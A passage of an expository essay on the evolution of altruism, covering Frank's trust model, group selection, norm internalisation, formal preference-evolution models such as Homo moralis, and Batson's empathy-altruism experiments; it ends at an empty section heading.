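The economist Robert Frank gave a different reason why selection might favour concern that doesn't depend on repayment. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he considered cases in which people do better if they can make others trust them. Suppose a good cook and a good manager could run a profitable restaurant together. Each could cheat without the other finding out, the cook by taking bribes from suppliers and the manager by stealing from the till. If both act only on self-interest, each will expect the other to cheat, so they won't open the restaurant. They can open it and prosper if both would feel bad about cheating and each can tell that the other is honest.

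Pretending to be unselfish does not work if other people can detect the pretence. Frank thought that signs that are hard to control, such as blushing, tone of voice and facial expression, revealed emotions such as guilt and sympathy. A person who really has these emotions attracts partners whom a calculating egoist loses. The emotions sometimes leave her worse off, because they also lead her to act fairly when nobody would find out if she didn't, as when she leaves a tip in a restaurant she will never visit again. Selection favours the emotions because of the gain from having partners, but her own goal might be to treat a partner fairly, to keep a promise for its own sake or to protect the partner from harm.

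One objection is that a cheat who can imitate the signs of honesty gets the partners without making the sacrifices honesty requires. Frank accepted that some cheats would succeed and expected honest people and cheats to coexist. Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each. When a cheat works with an honest person, the cheat earns 6 and the honest person earns nothing. Suppose also that an honest person can give up 1 to examine possible partners carefully enough to avoid cheats.

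If 90% of people are honest, honest people who choose a partner without checking for honesty earn 3.6 on average, while those who check earn only 3. Nobody has a reason to check, so cheats earn 5.6 and become more common. If only 60% are honest, choosing without checking earns an honest person 2.4 on average, so honest people check and earn 3. Cheats can then pair only with each other, so they earn 2 and become rarer. On these figures, the population settles at about 75% honest people.

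The model assumes that careful people can detect cheats. If cheats became perfect actors, checking for them would be useless and honesty would die out. A person might also be sincere when she makes a promise but lose her devotion once breaking it benefits her, in which case her face would have shown no deceit when she made it. Tooby and Cosmides raise a similar difficulty about fair-weather friends, who behave much like true friends when times are good. They think people learn most from what others do in a crisis, when helping requires sacrifice. Such help is harder to fake than a blush, but it comes too late for someone who has to choose a partner before any crisis.

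Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993 that people who had talked with strangers for half an hour predicted better than chance who would cooperate with them in a single game for money. This supports the claim that people can detect trustworthiness to some degree. It doesn't show whether those who cooperated cared about their partner, wanted to keep their word or wanted to avoid feeling guilty. It also doesn't show that this ability is good enough, or old enough, to have influenced human evolution.

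### The good of the group

A person may also care about her village, regiment or nation, including members who will never do anything for her. Darwin suggested that tribes whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat other tribes. But members who hold back share in the victory without taking the risk, which gives them an advantage over those who make sacrifices. Sober and Wilson defended the view that selection between groups can outweigh this advantage.

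Suppose, using invented figures, that there are two groups of 100 people each, and everyone would have two children if nobody helped. Each helper gives up the equivalent of half a child and produces benefits worth two children, which the whole group shares equally.

| | Group with 80 helpers | Group with 20 helpers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children per helper | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.86 |
| Children per non-helper | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.64 |
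| Helpers' share of parents | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Helpers' share of children | 77.5% | 16.5% | 52% |

Non-helpers have more children on average than helpers in each group, but helpers have more on average overall because most of them live in the group that has more children. This overall advantage cannot last if the groups remain separate, because the share of non-helpers will keep rising in each one. For helping to spread, people have to leave, mix and form new groups in which helpers are again concentrated.

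Many biologists reply that this is inclusive fitness described in other terms. On average, helpers in the example live in groups where 68% of people are helpers, and non-helpers live in groups where 32% are. The difference, 0.36, can serve as relatedness in Hamilton's rule if we take relatedness to measure how much more help goes to helpers than to others. Multiplying 0.36 by the benefit of 2 gives 0.72, which exceeds the cost of 0.5 by 0.22, the same as the difference between 2.86 and 2.64 in the table.

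The two calculations agree here. Defenders of group selection often accept this, but still think that describing competing groups can explain the causes better. Who is right matters little for the question of motives, because on either account helping spreads only if the benefits go mostly to other helpers, and neither account determines what the helpers want. A soldier might fight for his comrades' safety, for the honour of the regiment or for his own reputation.

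The resulting concern would probably extend only to group members and might come with hostility to outsiders. It could reach many strangers if people came to see them as members of their group, as citizens of a modern nation do. It is uncertain whether prehistoric groups differed enough genetically for this process to matter, because people moved and married between them. Groups can differ more in their customs than in their genes, since newcomers may adopt the customs of the group they join.

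### Acquired norms

People learn rules from those around them and often begin to value following these rules for their own sake. The economist Herbert Gintis called this the internalisation of norms and argued in 2003 that selection could have favoured it even though some norms require sacrifice. A child who readily adopts the rules of her elders may learn to keep clean, store food and avoid dangerous plants long before she understands the reasons. She may also adopt a rule about helping strangers in the same way.

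Suppose a person internalises ten rules. Nine each raise her fitness by 1 unit, and the tenth, to help strangers, lowers it by 3. She is still 6 units better off than someone who internalises nothing. Someone who adopted only the nine useful rules would gain 9, so why didn't selection produce people like that? The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1990 that people often can't tell which of society's teachings benefit them. Other people may also punish those who break the tenth rule, which reduces the gain from leaving it out.

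The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed a more detailed account of how people acquire norms, which Stich (2008) summarises in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality*. In their model, one mechanism identifies the rules that people in the surrounding culture usually punish others for breaking. A second stores these rules and detects when they apply. It then makes the person want to obey them and to punish those who don't, both as ends in themselves.

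An egoist might say that people obey norms to avoid feeling guilty. Stich replies that guilt usually comes after someone has done wrong, so it could motivate good conduct only if people expected it and wanted to avoid it. He does not think he returns a lost wallet for that reason, and his students seldom mentioned future guilt when he asked how they made such decisions. The exceptions were students from religious families who were thinking about sex. This evidence is weak, since Stich's survey was informal and people can be mistaken about their own motives.

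The goals that people acquire in this way need not involve helping others. Most societies also have rules about what to eat, whom to have sex with, how to dispose of the dead and how to show respect to people of high rank. Stich therefore doubts that human morality evolved mainly to make people cooperate. Sripada suggested that norms are useful because they coordinate behaviour. It may make little difference whether a camp divides its meat equally or lets the hunter choose first, but a hunter who follows a different rule from everyone else will get into quarrels. Selection could then favour a disposition to adopt whatever rules are common locally.

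Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, applies this to the origin of altruism. If a community has norms that require people to help in certain situations, its members may acquire terminal desires to do so. Another community's norms may require help in quite different situations, or not at all. Biological evolution would explain why people can acquire such desires, but we would need local history and culture to explain why they have these particular ones. Stich also allows that some altruistic desires, such as a parent's concern for her child, might have a more direct evolutionary explanation.

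Stich gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. First, the strongest experimental case for psychological altruism rests almost entirely on studies of American college students, who often differ from people elsewhere. Second, someone's terminal goals could plausibly change during her life. Stich imagines a child called Emma who obeys her community's norms because she believes God will punish her if she doesn't. She later loses this belief but still wants to obey some of the norms, even though she no longer thinks that doing so will get her anything else. Obeying those norms has become a terminal goal for her.

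For this never to happen, Stich argues, the mind would have to remember which belief led to each desire, and delete the desire whenever the belief changed. That seems unlikely. But an egoist can answer that Emma now obeys because she wants to feel like a good person or fears what her neighbours will think. Stich leaves such replies aside because he assumes, for the sake of argument, that psychological altruism exists. Emma's case therefore shows how altruism could vary between cultures if it exists, but isn't evidence that altruism exists.

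Wanting to follow a norm of helping is also different from wanting someone to be better off. Suppose Emma's community requires people to give food to travellers, and she finds that a traveller has already eaten. If she wanted only to follow the norm, she might press food on him anyway, but if she had the other-directed goal that he not be hungry, she would be content to put the food away. A mechanism that makes people want to obey rules might therefore produce many impersonal goals. Someone who feeds travellers because she ought to would need something more to come to care about them, perhaps living alongside them, as with Piccinini and Schulz's soldiers.

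Under the model, a norm can benefit anyone. It may require kindness to one's cousins or to all living things, and people who adopt it will follow it even where their ancestors would have gained nothing. Differences between cultures are good evidence that people learn many of their rules. The evidence that people want to follow these rules as ends in themselves is less direct, because approval and punishment nearly always give them another reason to comply.

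### Wanting what benefits nobody

People also devote themselves to things other than anyone's welfare, such as a proof, a well-made chair or a holy place. Natural selection could have produced such impersonal goals in at least four ways, and a single goal may have more than one origin.

Selection may have favoured some unselfish goals directly. Curiosity is the best candidate, because an animal that explores its surroundings learns things whose use it cannot foresee. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys repeatedly took apart a mechanical puzzle although they received no food for it. This suggests that primates explore for reasons other than getting food. The monkeys may simply have enjoyed handling the latches, however, so the result doesn't show that they wanted knowledge.

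Other impersonal goals may have begun as means to other ends. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, people have a reason to master skills that their companions value and cannot easily find elsewhere. A woodworker might take up her craft to earn respect, then come to care about the work itself and sand the inside of a cabinet that nobody will look into. Stich describes a runner who trains daily to reach the Olympics and keeps wanting to run long after he realises that he is too slow. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this the functional autonomy of motives. The evidence is mainly cases like these, and in each it is hard to rule out that the person has found a new reward, such as the pleasure of a morning run.

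People can also acquire goals from their culture. Another of Stich's examples is the desire to obey the 613 commandments of the Torah, which no gene produces and which people raised in other cultures rarely have. People do not always treat such goals as ordinary means to personal gain. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported on Israeli settlers and Palestinians who regarded land, or the right of refugees to return, as sacred. Offering them money as part of a peace deal made them more hostile to the deal, whereas a symbolic concession from the other side made them less hostile. Someone who wanted the land only for its material benefits should have welcomed the money. But someone who rejected it might still have valued her own honour or her standing among people who share the cause, and the participants were responding to imagined deals.

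Finally, some impersonal goals may be by-products that selection never favoured. Members of religious and political movements often call one another brothers or speak of a motherland, and some writers think this language draws on feelings that evolved for relatives. The research on siblings gives some reason to doubt this, since it suggests that shared households and a mother's care matter a good deal to such feelings, and followers of a cause may have neither in common. By-product explanations have the least evidence. The claim that a love of chess or of a flag is a side effect of some useful trait is testable only if it predicts who will have that love and when it will fade.

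## Which preferences survive selection in formal models

Economists study the evolution of motives with models in which people inherit utility functions. These models specify the exact conditions under which concern for others would spread, and sometimes how strong it would become. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered this method, now called the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992.

In a typical model, people meet in pairs and play a game. Each outcome gives both players a material payoff, which represents reproductive success. Each player picks the action that maximises her inherited utility function rather than this payoff. That function may put weight on her partner's payoff, on fairness or on anything else the modeller allows. People who earn higher material payoffs then leave more offspring, who inherit their utility functions.

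Modellers test a utility function by imagining a population in which everyone has it, then adding a few mutants with a different one. Mutants who earn less on average die out, while those who earn more spread. Alger and Weibull (2018) surveyed the field in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* to find out when selection favours *Homo oeconomicus*, a person whose utility is her own material payoff.

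A person who wants only material payoff aims at exactly what selection rewards. She does best when nobody else affects the result, as when she picks berries alone and judges the bushes correctly. But in dealings with other people, someone who wants something else can end up with a higher material payoff. This may happen because others know what that person wants and treat them differently, or because that person tends to meet people with the same preferences.

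### When others can see what a person wants

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Alger and Weibull's version, each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator nothing. *Homo oeconomicus* always defects, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

A few mutants now enter the population. They prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, but still prefer to defect against a defector. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, the mutants will defect against the rest of the population and can cooperate with one another. If they do cooperate and make up 1% of the population, they average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, while everyone else averages 1. Their lead grows as they spread.

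Visible preferences can also help people who never meet others who share them. In 1998 Helmut Bester and Güth studied games in which partners choose how much effort to make. Suppose a person earns (3 − x)x + ½xy when she puts in effort x and her partner puts in y. The last term means that each partner's effort makes the other's more productive, as in hunting large game. Two self-interested partners each put in 2 and earn 4.

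Suppose an altruist gives her partner's payoff a third as much weight as her own, and her self-interested partner knows this. She contributes about 2.18, which makes 2.05 his most profitable contribution. She earns 4.02 and he earns 4.18. But altruists are so rare at first that hardly any self-interested people have one as a partner. Self-interested people therefore still average about 4, and the altruists spread.

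The same reasoning favours spite when one person's effort makes another's less productive. Where food is scarce, whatever one person gathers leaves less for her neighbours. Someone who takes some satisfaction in her neighbours' losses will gather more than a self-interested person, and neighbours who know this will gather less, so she ends up better off. Alger and Weibull suggest that populations living by hunting large game may therefore have evolved more altruism than those living by gathering.

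Selection can also favour bullies, people who are known always to fight. Suppose two people want the same food. If both fight, each loses 1. If only one fights, the fighter earns 4 and the other nothing. If both yield, they share the food and earn 2 each. When two self-interested people meet, each fights with a probability of two thirds and earns two thirds on average. But a self-interested person yields to a bully, who then earns 4. Bullies spread until the losses from fighting each other cancel their advantage. If the only types are bullies and self-interested people, the population settles at 10/13 bullies (about 77%), and everyone then averages only about 0.15.

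Visible preferences therefore give no general advantage to kindness. Alger and Weibull report that Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved a broader result in 2007, that in almost all two-player games, some degree of almost any disposition, such as altruism or spite, does better than pure self-interest when others can see it. Frank's honest business partners, whose feelings show in their faces, are one example.

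### When preferences are hidden

Suppose instead that nobody can see anyone's preferences, and that people in a very large population meet at random. Others then treat a mutant as they treat everybody else, and a rare mutant almost never meets another mutant. If everyone else is self-interested, they already do what brings the highest material payoff given how the others behave, so a mutant who acts differently cannot earn more.

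*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) works out which outcomes are stable in two-player games with a finite number of actions. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing her action alone, and the equilibrium is strict if any such change would make her worse off. When preferences are hidden, every stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium is stable. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both players more if both adopted it. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore stable when preferences are hidden but not when they are visible.

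The result for hidden preferences describes how people behave but leaves open what they want. If everyone in a population defects, a person who defects because she gains more that way earns the same as one who simply likes defecting, so selection favours neither. Some economists have found these models disappointing for this reason. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) quotes Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson's complaint that the approach "leads to no new results" when preferences are hidden.

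Real people can read one another to some extent. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict equilibrium can become unstable if people sometimes see a partner's preferences perfectly, even very rarely. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutants who recognised each other in one meeting out of a hundred could cooperate in that meeting and defect in the rest. Pardo's *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017) showed that a nearly uninformative signal does not destabilise the equilibrium, however often people receive it. How clearly people see each other's preferences may therefore matter more to selection than how often they do.

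Population size matters too, because a person who refuses low offers can reduce everyone's earnings as proposer except her own. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler studied a game in which one person proposes how to divide 2 units and a second accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, both get nothing. Everyone plays each role once. Suppose that everyone proposes to keep 1.9, and that only one person in a group of ten refuses such offers. She earns 1.9 as proposer and nothing as responder. Each of the others has a one-in-nine chance of making an offer to her, so they average 1.9 × 8/9 + 0.1, or about 1.79, which is less than she earns. In a group of a hundred, they would average about 1.98, which is more. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that for a wide class of games with hidden preferences, self-interest is stable once the population is large enough, but prehistoric groups may have been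 too small for this result to apply.

### When like meets like

People rarely meet at random. They deal mostly with relatives, neighbours and people who had the same teachers, many of whom share their inherited or acquired preferences. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo moralis*, asked which utility functions would survive under such assortment if preferences were hidden and the population very large. They allowed almost any continuous utility function, and one family stood out:

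U(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

Here x is the person's own action, y is her partner's, and π is her material payoff. The first part is the payoff she actually gets, and the second is the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does. Alger and Weibull call someone with this utility function *Homo moralis* and call k her degree of morality, because the second part resembles Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. She is *Homo oeconomicus* when k is 0, and when k is 1 she always does what would be best if everyone did it.

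Selection favours the k that equals the degree of assortment, σ, which is the chance that a rare mutant's partner is also a mutant. Suppose everyone does y except a few mutants, who do x. A mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and someone who does y with probability 1 − σ, so her average payoff is (1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x). This is the utility function of *Homo moralis* with k equal to σ. A population of such people therefore already does whatever would give a rare mutant the highest average payoff, so no mutant can do better by acting differently.

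Between siblings, σ is 1/2, the same as their relatedness, if one copy of a rare allele is enough to produce the trait. Theodore Bergstrom showed in 1995 that if two copies are needed, stable behaviour between siblings fits a different mixture, with a weight of 3/5 on one's own payoff, 1/5 on the payoff one would get if the sibling acted the same way, and 1/5 on the sibling's payoff.

A donation game shows what k does. Each of two people can give up 1 to provide the other with 3. If both give, each ends up with 2. Whatever her partner does, giving lowers a person's actual payoff by 1. But if her partner acted as she does, giving would bring her 2 and not giving would bring her nothing. *Homo moralis* therefore gives if

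2k > 1 × (1 − k)

which simplifies to k > 1/3. In general she gives if k times the benefit exceeds the cost. This is Hamilton's rule with k in place of relatedness.

An altruist who puts weight k on her partner's payoff would act the same way. Giving takes 1 from her and adds 3 to her partner, which she counts as 3k, so she too gives when k exceeds 1/3. Nobody could tell from this game whether a person cares about her partner or wants to do what would be best if both players did it.

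They differ in a coordination game. Suppose each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The partner chooses B.

| | Utility of choosing A | Utility of choosing B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist with weight k | 0 | 1 + k | B, whatever k is |
| *Homo moralis* | 2k | 1 | A if k exceeds 1/2 |

The altruist joins her partner at B because that is better for both of them. *Homo moralis* with a k above 1/2 chooses A because the result would be good if he chose it too. He doesn't, so both get nothing, and her choice has harmed her partner as well as herself.

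A population of altruists could remain stuck at B, since each would choose B as long as the others did. If assortment (σ) exceeded 1/2, mutants who chose A would meet each other more than half the time and spread, because they would earn 2σ on average while everyone else earned 1. A population of *Homo moralis* with the right k would never have been stuck at B.

This person has a utility function, but Alger and Weibull's working paper *Homo Moralis* (2012) points out that she is not in general an expected-utility maximiser. At k = 1/2, she is indifferent between A and B in the coordination game, since each gives her a utility of 1. An expected-utility maximiser would be equally happy to toss a coin between them, but she gives the coin toss a utility of only 0.625, because if both players tossed coins they would often fail to match.

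If people can see each other's preferences and also tend to meet their own kind, the preferences that selection favours again depend on the game. Alger and Weibull considered only altruistic preferences in this case. The favoured weight on the partner's payoff equals σ if neither person's effort affects how productive the other's is. It is higher if their efforts reinforce each other and lower if they get in each other's way. In one of their models, adult siblings work for food and may share it, and the favoured altruism between them is weaker in harsher environments, even though sharing saves more lives where food is uncertain. People in harsh places have to work hard, so a slightly less generous sibling who works less can count on the other having food to share.

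### Neighbours on a grid

Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, simulated assortment by letting children settle near their parents. People occupied 60% of the squares of a 30 × 30 grid. Each person played a prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour, of whom there were at most eight. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1.1 and the cooperator lost 1.

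Each person inherited a "friendliness" between 0 and 1, the weight she put on her neighbours' average payoff instead of her own. With these payoffs, someone with a friendliness above about 0.05 cooperates if all her neighbours cooperated in the previous round, and someone above about 0.48 cooperates even if they all defected. In each round 5% of people died, and children of the survivors replaced them. People with higher payoffs had more children, and friendliness gave no other advantage.

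Grund and colleagues set up their model to be unfavourable to cooperation. Everyone began with no friendliness and defected, and when a child's friendliness differed from its parent's, it was lower four times out of five. Selfishness persisted when children moved to random empty squares, but not when they settled in the nearest one. In that case friendliness stayed low for some time, then rose within a few generations, and most people began to cooperate.

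Cooperation spreads quickly because some people cooperate only when others do. A person who cooperates unconditionally usually does badly among defectors and leaves few children. But if her neighbours happen to be a little friendly, her example may lead some of them to cooperate, and their example may win over others. The whole neighbourhood then earns more and has more children. In the end people differ widely in friendliness, as they do in experiments.

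Grund and colleagues present the model as working without punishment, reputation or favouritism towards relatives. Nobody in it recognises relatives, but children who settle beside their parents still live among them, so people with the same inherited friendliness meet more often than they would by chance. The simulation therefore agrees with Alger and Weibull's result more than it conflicts with it, and it adds an account of how friendliness could arise in a population that has none. Grund and colleagues also suggest that differences in migration may explain why concern for others is more common in some parts of the world, but they did not test this.

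### Choosing partners

People meet by chance or because they live nearby, but they also leave partners who treat them badly and look for better ones. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026; preprint revised August 2026) analyses a model in which everyone can do this. In the model, no two people stay apart if both would prefer to be partners, and partners can agree to toss a coin or take turns when a task requires different roles.

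Suppose, with invented figures, that two partners do best when one hunts and gets 4 while the other looks after the camp and gets 2. Self-interested partners may fail to cooperate in this way. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, they would both defect, even if they had chosen each other freely. People who care only about the pair's total would cooperate, but because the total is 6 whoever hunts, they are content to look after the camp forever, and a partner who insists on hunting will always get the 4.

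Wang and Wu describe two kinds of people who avoid both problems. The "morally constrained selfish" care about their own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as high as it can be. If one of them always gets 2, they will leave, find someone else in the same position and take turns getting the larger share, so that each averages 3. No pair can produce more than 6, so no other type can average more than 3. The "parochial efficient" care about the pair's total, but only when their partner is of their own type. They seek each other out, and if one of them gets the smaller share, the larger share goes to someone with the same preferences. If everyone can see everyone else's type, both kinds do at least as well as any rival in every game, whether they are rare or common.

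If types are hidden, morally constrained selfish people can lose this advantage. One who is stuck with a payoff of 2 may be wise to stay where she is rather than accept a stranger's offer to take turns, because the stranger may be of another type and break the agreement. A parochial efficient person gets nothing she values from partners of other types, so she risks nothing by leaving them, and she continues to do at least as well as any rival.

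Neither kind is *Homo moralis*, which considers what would happen if both partners did the same thing. Wang and Wu's partners do best by taking different roles, and their preferences rank one concern above another instead of weighing them. Wang and Wu report that no weighted average of one's own payoff and the pair's total succeeds in every game.

The model makes the demanding assumptions that searching for a partner takes no time and that, even when types are hidden, people know how common each type is among those who carry a given visible label. It also requires the parochial person to care about her partner's inherited type, which she cannot observe. Real people might come closest to this by caring about those who share their dialect or religion, but a rival could learn to imitate such signs.

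### What the modeller decides in advance

The results depend on which preferences the modeller includes. Bester and Güth originally allowed only self-interest and altruism, and reported that self-interest was stable in games where people's efforts interfere with each other. In 2000 Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov pointed out that spite would have won in those games if the model had included it. Grund and colleagues likewise considered only degrees of friendliness, so their simulation cannot show whether another preference, such as that of *Homo moralis*, would have replaced friendliness.

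Most models also contain a single game, whereas people inherit one set of preferences for a lifetime of different situations. Galeazzi and Franke instead had players compete in thousands of randomly generated games. Some players had no idea what their partner would do, so they guarded against the worst case. Some of these guarded against the lowest payoff and others against the greatest regret, meaning how far their payoff might fall short of the best they could have got against the partner's action. When the others guarded against regret, a player averaged about 6.6 per game by doing the same and about 6.5 by guarding against a low payoff. The study included only four kinds of preference, but it shows that *Homo oeconomicus* can lose even when preferences are hidden and players are matched at random, if she is also very cautious.

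In nearly all these models, the players reach an equilibrium at once. Even players who know nothing of each other's preferences behave as if they had already learned how the population plays. Modellers defend this by assuming that people adjust their behaviour much faster than selection changes their preferences. That seems reasonable for a game people play every week, but less so for rare events such as a famine or a fire, when helping may matter most to reproduction.

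Alger and Weibull also point out that modellers usually treat the material payoff as if it were reproductive fitness. More food or money may bring more children, but an extra meal raises a starving person's fertility far more than a well-fed person's. A well-fed woman who weighed her starving brother's fitness equally with her own might therefore give him most of her food, and an observer who counted only meals would overestimate her altruism. It is therefore unclear whether a favoured k of 1/2 should describe how people share food or how they would trade one life for another.

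### From utility functions to motives

Even if a model is right about which utility function survives, it takes further argument to show what people with that function want. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016) try to supply that argument in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*.

*Homo oeconomicus* need not be an egoist, even though the part of the function that represents a person's own payoff looks selfish. The payoff stands for reproductive success, and a healthy child, a romantic partner or a lasting collaboration contributes to that as much as wealth does. Clavien and Chapuisat therefore think that love for a child could be one of the mechanisms behind this part of the function. A parent who runs into a burning house because she wants her child to live may be maximising her own "material payoff" in the modeller's sense.

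The part weighted by k has even more possible explanations. A person might calculate that contributing to a joint project will benefit her when most people around her are like her. She might trust those who share her norms, or want to treat others as she would like them to treat her. She might have grown up among cooperative people and become cooperative for life.

Clavien and Chapuisat add that k could represent a belief, the probability a person gives to her partner's doing the same as she does. On that reading, the formula for *Homo moralis* is the expected payoff of an egoist who thinks others are likely to act as she does. One could test this with the coordination game. If a player chose A because she expected her partner to choose it too, she should switch to B on learning that he has already chosen B. If she wants to do what would be best if everyone did it, she may stay with A.

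They do not count concern for the common good or the golden rule as psychological altruism, because it isn't directed at particular individuals. This seems right for the golden rule, since wanting to follow a rule is an impersonal goal. It is less convincing for the common good, because someone who wants everybody in her village to have enough to eat wants something for each of them, even if she doesn't know all their names.

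Clavien and Chapuisat conclude that people can be psychologically altruistic, and that this altruism evolved because people mostly directed it at those who contributed to their own fitness, such as children, romantic partners and friends who returned help over many years. The conclusion is plausible, but little of it follows from the mathematics. The formula for *Homo moralis* has no term for the partner's welfare. For parental love, Clavien and Chapuisat rely on Sober and Wilson's claim that a direct desire to help is more reliable than a self-interested one, but Stich's objections weaken that claim.

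They also argue that if people had an altruistic utility function, with a fixed weight on their partner's payoff in every situation, it would most likely come from empathy or a genuine desire to help. But the hedonistic parent, who helps in order to end her own distress, would make the same choices if her distress rose and fell with her child's losses. Economists who estimate these weights in the laboratory face the same ambiguity about motive.

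## Experiments on whether people help for the other's sake

Helping usually makes the other person better off and may also leave the helper relieved, proud or free from blame, so the act alone doesn't show which of these she wanted for its own sake. Sober and Wilson doubted that psychology could answer this question without evolutionary theory, but experimenters have tried to separate the possible goals.

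Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, point out that people work out each other's motives every day. In their example, Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, a well-off colleague. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or only wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. She lost interest in Frank once she could go without him, so her attention was probably a means of getting to the concert.

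Testing why people help requires a similar change of circumstances. The experimenter picks a selfish goal that helping might serve and gives some participants an easier way to reach it. Participants who then stop helping were probably after that goal, while those who still help must have another reason, which could also be selfish.

The psychologist Daniel Batson used this method for four decades to test his empathy-altruism hypothesis. He holds that empathy, which he defines as feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need, produces a terminal goal of relieving that need. He distinguishes empathy from personal distress, which is feeling alarmed, anxious or upset and gives people a selfish reason to help. He accepts that much helping is selfish.

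### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson and four colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 1981. Each of the 44 participants, all women, watched a recording that she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while trying to do a task. Elaine was working with the researchers. After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. An assistant in the recording suggested that the participant might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would.

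The researchers varied empathy by showing each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were very similar to the participant's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. The researchers also varied how easily participants could escape, telling them that if they refused to help, they could leave (one group) or would have to watch eight more trials (the other).

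Someone who only wants to end her own distress can do so by helping or by leaving, so she should help less when leaving is easy, however much empathy she feels. If she wants Elaine to stop suffering, leaving doesn't achieve that. The table gives the share of participants who agreed to take Elaine's place.

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine very different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
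| Elaine very similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

An easy escape greatly reduced helping when empathy was low but not when it was high. Each group had only eleven people, so the difference between the two high-empathy groups, 91% and 82%, is a single person. The important contrast is among people with an easy escape, where two of eleven helped when empathy was low and ten of eleven when it was high. Batson and Shaw report that more than half a dozen experiments with this design produced the same pattern, with an easy escape reducing helping only among people who felt more distress than empathy.

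Empathy had less effect when helping was very unpleasant. In one later version, the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", and even participants who felt considerable empathy tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with altruism, since a person can want Elaine to be spared but want even more to avoid the shocks.

Critics replied that leaving the room may not end the distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a daughter who would expect to keep thinking about her mother if she abandoned her in grave trouble. If participants with high empathy likewise expected to keep thinking about Elaine, a purely selfish wish to avoid distress would lead them to help whether or not they could leave.

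Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this objection in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could forget about the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected forgetting to be fairly easy. The experiment is close to offering Lincoln a drug to make him forget the piglets, and it counts against his explanation as a general account of helping. It is weaker evidence against the kind of motive Stich describes, in which a parent has the fixed representation "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad", because nothing an experimenter told her would change it.

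### Avoiding blame

People who feel empathy may also help because they expect others to condemn them if they don't. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues asked students to read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. They asked some readers to imagine how Janet felt and others to stay objective and focus on how she got her message across. They then unexpectedly invited the readers to spend time with her as part of a study of long-term relationships.

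Some participants believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused to help, while others believed that nobody would know. Each participant in the second group was the only person who had read the notes. They replied in a sealed envelope to a professor who seemed to know nothing of Janet's loneliness, and Janet would never learn that anyone had been asked to help. Participants who felt more empathy offered more help in both conditions, so fear of what other people would think does not explain why they offered more.

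People might still help only to avoid feeling guilty. Batson and colleagues tested this in 1988 by giving people excuses not to help. In one experiment, participants could pledge time to a young woman in need after seeing that either five or two of seven other students had agreed to help her. Refusing is easier to justify when most others have refused, but the other students' responses affected only whether participants with low empathy helped.

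In another experiment, participants could work on a task with numbers or a task with letters. Each correct answer on one task earned them a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and each correct answer on the other spared a fellow student one electric shock. The researchers told some participants that most people preferred the type of material used in the raffle task. These participants could tell themselves that they had chosen the raffle task because it was more enjoyable, but those with high empathy did not use this excuse.

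The most revealing experiment measured how hard people tried to qualify to help. Participants could volunteer to take a student's remaining electric shocks, but only if they passed a test. The researchers told some of them that most people passed and others that most people failed. Someone who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer, make little effort on the hard test and fail without blame. Participants with low empathy did worse when they thought the test was hard, whereas those with high empathy did better. The extra effort is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid guilt, since failing the hard test would also have spared them guilt, with less work and no shocks.

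However, many people believe that God sees everything they do, so they would not expect sealed envelopes, or an excuse that deceived other people, to hide a refusal from God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if participants thought God would be more likely to punish them for ignoring someone they felt empathy for, they would behave just as Batson expects altruists to. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* call it surprising that Batson never tested this, because he had studied religion and helping. In 1989 he and his colleagues concluded that two common forms of religious commitment among Christians were associated with more helping, but for selfish reasons. Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the Janet experiment with people who don't believe in divine punishment.

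### Feeling better

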